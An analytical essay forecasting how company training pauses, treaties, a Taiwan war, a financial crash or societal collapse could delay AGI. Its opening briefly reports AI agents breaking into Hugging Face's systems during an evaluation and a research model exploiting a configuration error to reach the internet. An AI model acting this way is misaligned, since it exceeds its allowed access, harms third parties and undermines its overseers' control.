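In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and applied to its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks.

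In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days, which puts the start at 20 September.

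The longest pause began in November. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the delay.

| Company | Period in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
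|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks after the July incident | RL on its latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale work |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August | Riskier RL environments, outside cybersecurity evaluations | Other training |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Attempts by AI agents to break its defences |
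| Anthropic | November to January or later | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI's two general training pauses add up to 25 days, and some research continued during them. The new safeguards may delay OpenAI more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. If that applied to everything the company does, it would set OpenAI back by about seven weeks at its recent pace of fourfold growth in computing power a year. The company also mentioned great cost and delays to frontier research, but did not say how long the delays were.

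Anthropic's delay should likewise set back its progress by less than the delay's full length. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged that continuing research will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. But Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and they can't come up with many ideas for better models while they do that work. Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security in January.

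Outsiders can't check much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because the company also disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

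### What ends a voluntary pause

A pause by one company can delay the first AGI by at most the company's lead over its rivals, unless they were relying on its ideas or example. If the leader is four months ahead and pauses for a year, its rivals keep working, and one of them builds the first AGI about four months later than the leader would have.

AI companies have short leads over their rivals. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of models it could no longer control, but rolled back that promise in February 2026.

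The commercial pressure to resume may be weaker than this suggests. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian market report, says Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying users. The rest paid for training, research and free users, so slower development could make the company more profitable. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. If all the leading companies slowed together, their investors might not mind much.

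In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slowing AI progress without pausing it, to a pace that would still seem fast. He had in mind a slowdown of "an extra year or two". In November he announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. He also wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

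How much such a wait would delay AGI depends on how often companies train new models. Suppose each generation takes three months to train and each one is needed to design the next. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 15%, while a 90-day wait doubles it, so two years of work would take four. That delay is close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for. A 60-day wait would add about 16 months to the same work. These are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. They also assume that the law applies everywhere that matters, but Congress can't bind Chinese companies.

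### Bans and treaties

A national ban can stop large training runs in one country within days, since data centres are hard to hide and their owners are easy to sue. Companies could still sell existing models and would probably keep their chips. But as with a company pause, work would continue elsewhere. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe needs many years of slowdown and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they can without losing.

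So a long halt almost certainly needs a treaty, and two detailed proposals exist. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario and considers it plausible enough to aim for, but does not predict it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The treaty has no fixed end date and would last until people could develop AI without the risk of catastrophe.

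Neither proposal gives the probability that governments will adopt it, and MIRI's researchers concede that the political will doesn't yet exist. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. He gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on one before AI crosses a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. If the United States had opened talks when he wrote, he would have given them only a 15% chance of success. His 40% estimate allows for a disaster that frightens people, growing public unease, or a new American government. Lotz reports that power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing.

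The chance that a treaty delays AGI is lower than 40%, because Alexander expects AGI about ten years before the point of no return, at the median, so many of his pauses would start after AGI existed. If half of them start early enough, there is a 20% chance of a delay of decades. His median for AGI, 2034, assumes no international pause. Adding that chance moves the median to about 2039 or 2040, whether the pauses last 20 years or 50. This substantial shift comes almost entirely from one person's guess about diplomacy.

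### How long a treaty could hold

Software progress may make a treaty ineffective even if everyone obeys it. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to one ten-thousandth of the computing power AGI would need with the software available at signing. If researchers keep tripling software efficiency every year, the permitted runs become large enough for AGI after about eight years. If restrictions slow research so that efficiency only doubles every two years, it takes about 27. A treaty that limits only computing power is likely to delay AGI for years. To delay it for generations, a treaty would also have to restrict research or keep lowering its limit.

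Alexander is less optimistic about a complete stop than about a slowdown, because small groups outside American and Chinese control could eventually race ahead with the hardware they have. MIRI's researchers also warn that new development methods could make their treaty less effective.

Governments could go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Anyone who openly broke the treaty would then need years to rebuild them, which would give the others time to respond. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be worth far more than if everybody still had millions, so the temptation to cheat might grow just as inspections became routine.

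Past restrictions on technology have lasted anywhere from months to half a century:

| Restriction | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some genetic engineering experiments, by voluntary agreement | 1974–1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California |
| New genetically modified crops in the European Union | 1998–2004 | Approvals resumed after a trade complaint by the United States and others |
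| American funding for experiments that could make some viruses more dangerous | 2014–2017 | The government introduced case-by-case review |
| Civil supersonic flight over American land | From 1973 | A presidential order in 2025 told regulators to lift the ban |
| Nuclear power in Italy | From a referendum in 1987 | Voters rejected a return to it in 2011 |
| Biological weapons | From 1975 | The treaty remains in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years |

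The three short restrictions affected work that many people wanted to resume, and ended when someone offered safety rules or threatened trade penalties. Supporters of the longer ones gave up less, because airlines could fly slower aircraft, Italy could import electricity, and armies had other weapons. A ban on AI looks more like the short ones, because AI is extremely valuable and a country that gives it up may fall behind its rivals. But frontier AI needs enormous data centres and a few very specialised factories, so inspectors could monitor it much more easily than a biology laboratory.

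The Italian ban also shows why the scope of a restriction matters. Other countries kept building reactors, so the ban did not stop nuclear technology from existing. A forecaster looking for precedents for a delay to AGI should count only restrictions that covered nearly everyone able to do the work. Very few of those lasted for decades, and this table includes only a handful of well-known cases, so it can't be used to estimate an average duration.

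### A war over Taiwan

Taiwan had about 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2019, and South Korea had the rest, according to a still-cited industry estimate from 2021. Taiwan's share has fallen since. TSMC started producing advanced chips in Arizona around the end of 2024, and has said that Arizona should eventually have about 30% of its capacity for its newest generations of chips. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States can also make advanced chips, but redesigning a TSMC chip for another company's factories takes months or years.

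These factories can't easily make up for the loss of Taiwan within two years. As of 2025, TSMC still had to send chips from Arizona back to Taiwan to join them to their memory, so the Arizona plant depended on Taiwan too. The memory comes mostly from South Korea, and a war nearby could interrupt shipping. Replacement factories would take the usual three to five years to build, and ASML would need to replace probably several years' worth of its lithography machines.

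Suppose a war cuts the world's output of new AI chips by 90% for four years, after which output returns to its old level and starts growing again. Installed chips would keep running and researchers in California could keep working, but computing power would end up nearly four years behind. If software still improved threefold a year, AGI would arrive about 1.8 years late. If software progress slowed in proportion to computing power, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the delay would be close to the full four years.

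A government could shorten the delay by pooling chips already in use, which might give one project about a year's growth in computing power. If a blockade ended with Taiwan's chip factories intact, its engineers still there, and electricity and chemicals available, output might recover within months.

Forecasters have estimated the odds of a war much more often than its length. The Taiwan forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected are several years old, and they don't cover how many conflicts would destroy chip factories, which matters more for AGI than how many begin. A two-month blockade and a campaign of missile strikes on factories would both count as a conflict, though the blockade might delay AGI by weeks and the strikes by years.

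A war over Taiwan could delay AGI by decades only if it became nuclear, led to a treaty, or left the survivors too poor to build chip factories. Other rich countries have the money and much of the knowledge to build these factories, and such a war would give them a strong reason to do so.

### A financial crash

AI companies now depend heavily on borrowed money. According to Világgazdaság, AI-related borrowing in 2026 totals more than $500 billion. The largest cloud companies account for $279 billion of that, over two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025. In three months, the premium investors demanded for the risk of lending rose by 5.57 percentage points for CoreWeave and 1.78 points for the software company Oracle. CoreWeave's increase would add roughly $56 million a year to the interest on each new billion dollars of debt.

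OpenAI might spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, about 80% more than earlier forecasts, according to the same report. A company that does this has to keep finding new investors, so a crash could stop its expansion suddenly. Cloud companies with steady profits could keep expanding, but more slowly. Bond investors have begun to distinguish between the two groups, which suggests that a crash would affect them unevenly and might leave the richest companies with a larger share of the world's chips.

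A crash doesn't destroy existing data centres. The Nasdaq stock index fell by nearly 80% after the internet bubble burst in 2000 and didn't regain its peak until 2015. But the number of internet users more than doubled between 2000 and 2005, and later companies used the cables laid during the boom. Bankrupt AI companies would similarly leave behind chips that researchers could rent cheaply, although chips go out of date much faster than cables.

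Suppose a crash halves the growth rate of computing power for three years, from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold a year. The world would lose a year and a half of growth. AGI would arrive about eight months late if software research continued as before, and about 18 months late if software research slowed in proportion. Neither figure includes any catch-up when investors return.

AI research has been through longer funding droughts. Its two "winters", one in the 1970s and one from the late 1980s into the 1990s, each lasted roughly five to ten years because funders had decided that the technology didn't work. That would be harder to believe of systems that already bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, so another winter of that length would probably happen only if AI progress stalled for technical reasons, a possibility that forecasters should include in the baseline. In their 2043 estimate,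 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave depressions the smallest derailment risk of their five factors. The main argument for a larger risk is how much AI now depends on debt.

### Societal collapse

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill enough people to end advanced industry, including the production of almost everything AI needs. The machines that print chips contain parts from thousands of suppliers, and chips already in use would gradually fail, with nobody to replace them. Books, code and trained models might survive, but they would be of little use to people without reliable electricity.

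Recovery from war or collapse has taken anywhere from years to centuries. West German industry passed its prewar output around 1950, five years after defeat, with foreign aid and plenty of trained workers. After the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC, people in mainland Greece stopped writing for roughly 400 years. The German case is a better guide if part of the industrial world survives. If none of it does, the Greek case at least shows that people can lose a useful skill for many generations, although copies of the relevant books now exist on every continent.

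Estimates of the probability of such disasters differ widely. Alexander, who calls his numbers fake, guesses that humanity has a 5% chance of destroying itself with nuclear weapons during a 30-year AI pause. He adds 5% each for biological weapons and a slow social decline. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in a thousand from nuclear war and about one in thirty from engineered pandemics. Alexander's figure for nuclear weapons is about 50 times Ord's, though it covers less than a third of the time.

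Differing definitions may explain part of that gap, since a war could wreck industry for a century without permanently ruining humanity's prospects. For an AGI forecast, such a war matters as much as extinction. A collapse lasting generations must therefore be more probable than extinction, but nobody knows how much more.

A 30-year treaty would also allow 30 more years for catastrophes that could derail AGI. Alexander's guesses imply about a 14% chance that at least one would happen in that time, so a treaty that everyone meant to be temporary could lead to AGI never being built.

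### Disruptions that the trend already contains

AI progressed quickly through a series of disruptions, with METR's time horizon continuing to double about every seven months. The COVID-19 pandemic closed offices and laboratories from 2020, and a chip shortage lasted into 2023. In 2022, Russia invaded Ukraine in February, technology shares fell sharply, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October.

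A forecaster who extends that trend therefore doesn't need to allow further for ordinary recessions, shortages and trade disputes. A forecast of the fastest technically feasible progress should even be slightly earlier, because these setbacks probably slowed the trend.

The trend includes no ban on frontier training, no war that closed TSMC's factories and no economic collapse, but this is weak evidence that such events are unlikely. If an event of this size had a 10% chance of happening each year, there would still be a 48% chance of seeing none in seven years. That period is too short to distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 10% one, so forecasters have to estimate the risk from other evidence.

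Export controls could delay AGI in 2026 and bring it forward in 2036. They have made it harder for Chinese companies to buy chips, which slows one of the two leading countries. But Ord suggests in his Forethought essay that the controls may have backfired by 2035, since China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. A world with two complete chip industries would recover from a war over Taiwan faster than one that depends on Taiwan alone.

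Any trend that includes the second half of 2026 will also reflect some weeks lost to that year's pauses, so a forecaster who expects more pauses of the same kind doesn't need to add extra time for them.

### Do most delays end within a few years?

The case for short delays rests on competition. AGI would be worth trillions of dollars and might determine the strongest military power, so anyone who stops gives rivals an advantage. OpenAI's general training pauses of 2026 ended within two weeks. Companies would rush to rebuild after a war and buy cheap chips after a crash. Even the chief executive who delayed his own company's next model wrote in a November essay, quoted by Lifland, that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

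The argument for long delays is that a treaty or an economic collapse can remove the competition that ends shorter delays. A treaty that both superpowers prefer to a race removes the motive to compete, because each side knows that cheating would restart the race. Once such a treaty has lasted ten years, companies will have found other business, researchers will have changed fields and voters will have grown used to a world without AGI. An economic collapse removes the competitors themselves.

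Both cases are right, but about different shocks. Company pauses, crashes and most wars would probably delay AGI by between a few weeks and four years. Treaties and collapses could delay it for decades, and on present evidence a forecaster can defend anything from a few percent to perhaps 20% for the chance that one happens before AGI. Nothing sets a latest date for AGI, but that claim depends on a treaty holding back a technology this valuable or an industrial civilisation collapsing, and neither has happened before. The other derailments usually listed add little to the chance of a very late arrival.

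If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2027, countries would have about a year to negotiate a treaty, agree on inspections and verify each other's chip counts. A government might still halt its own companies in that time, and a hurried halt could lead to a treaty. If AGI would otherwise arrive in the late 2030s, there would be time for several elections and perhaps a frightening accident, but small groups would also have more time to learn how to develop AGI without large data centres.

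### Evidence that would narrow the range

The date Anthropic starts pretraining will be early evidence of how long voluntary pauses last. If it starts in January, the delay will have lasted about as long as planned. If it extends the delay while rivals release better models, voluntary pauses can last under more competition than they have so far. Catch-up will be hard to measure in this case because six weeks is shorter than the usual gap between models. A pause of six months or more would be much more informative, especially if the company published what its researchers did during it.

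The main developments to watch on national restrictions are a waiting period of 60 to 90 days passed by Congress and any similar move by China. A joint American and Chinese inspection of even one data centre would be stronger evidence for a lasting treaty than speeches. Evidence that small laboratories could keep up with the frontier on old chips would suggest that restrictions would delay AGI less.

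The delay from a Taiwan war depends on how many AI chips companies could make, package and fit with memory outside Taiwan. TSMC and its customers know this number better than anyone, and could publish it for 2027 and 2030. An economic crash that halved AI investment would show whether progress in AI capabilities slows within a year or so, or continues through software research on existing chips.

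Forecasters could help most by asking how long disruptions and bans would last. Existing questions cover whether China will invade Taiwan or whether a treaty will exist by some date. Better questions would be how long advanced chip production in Taiwan would stay below half its prewar level if China invaded, and how likely a treaty signed before 2030 would be to still limit AI training in 2040 and in 2060.
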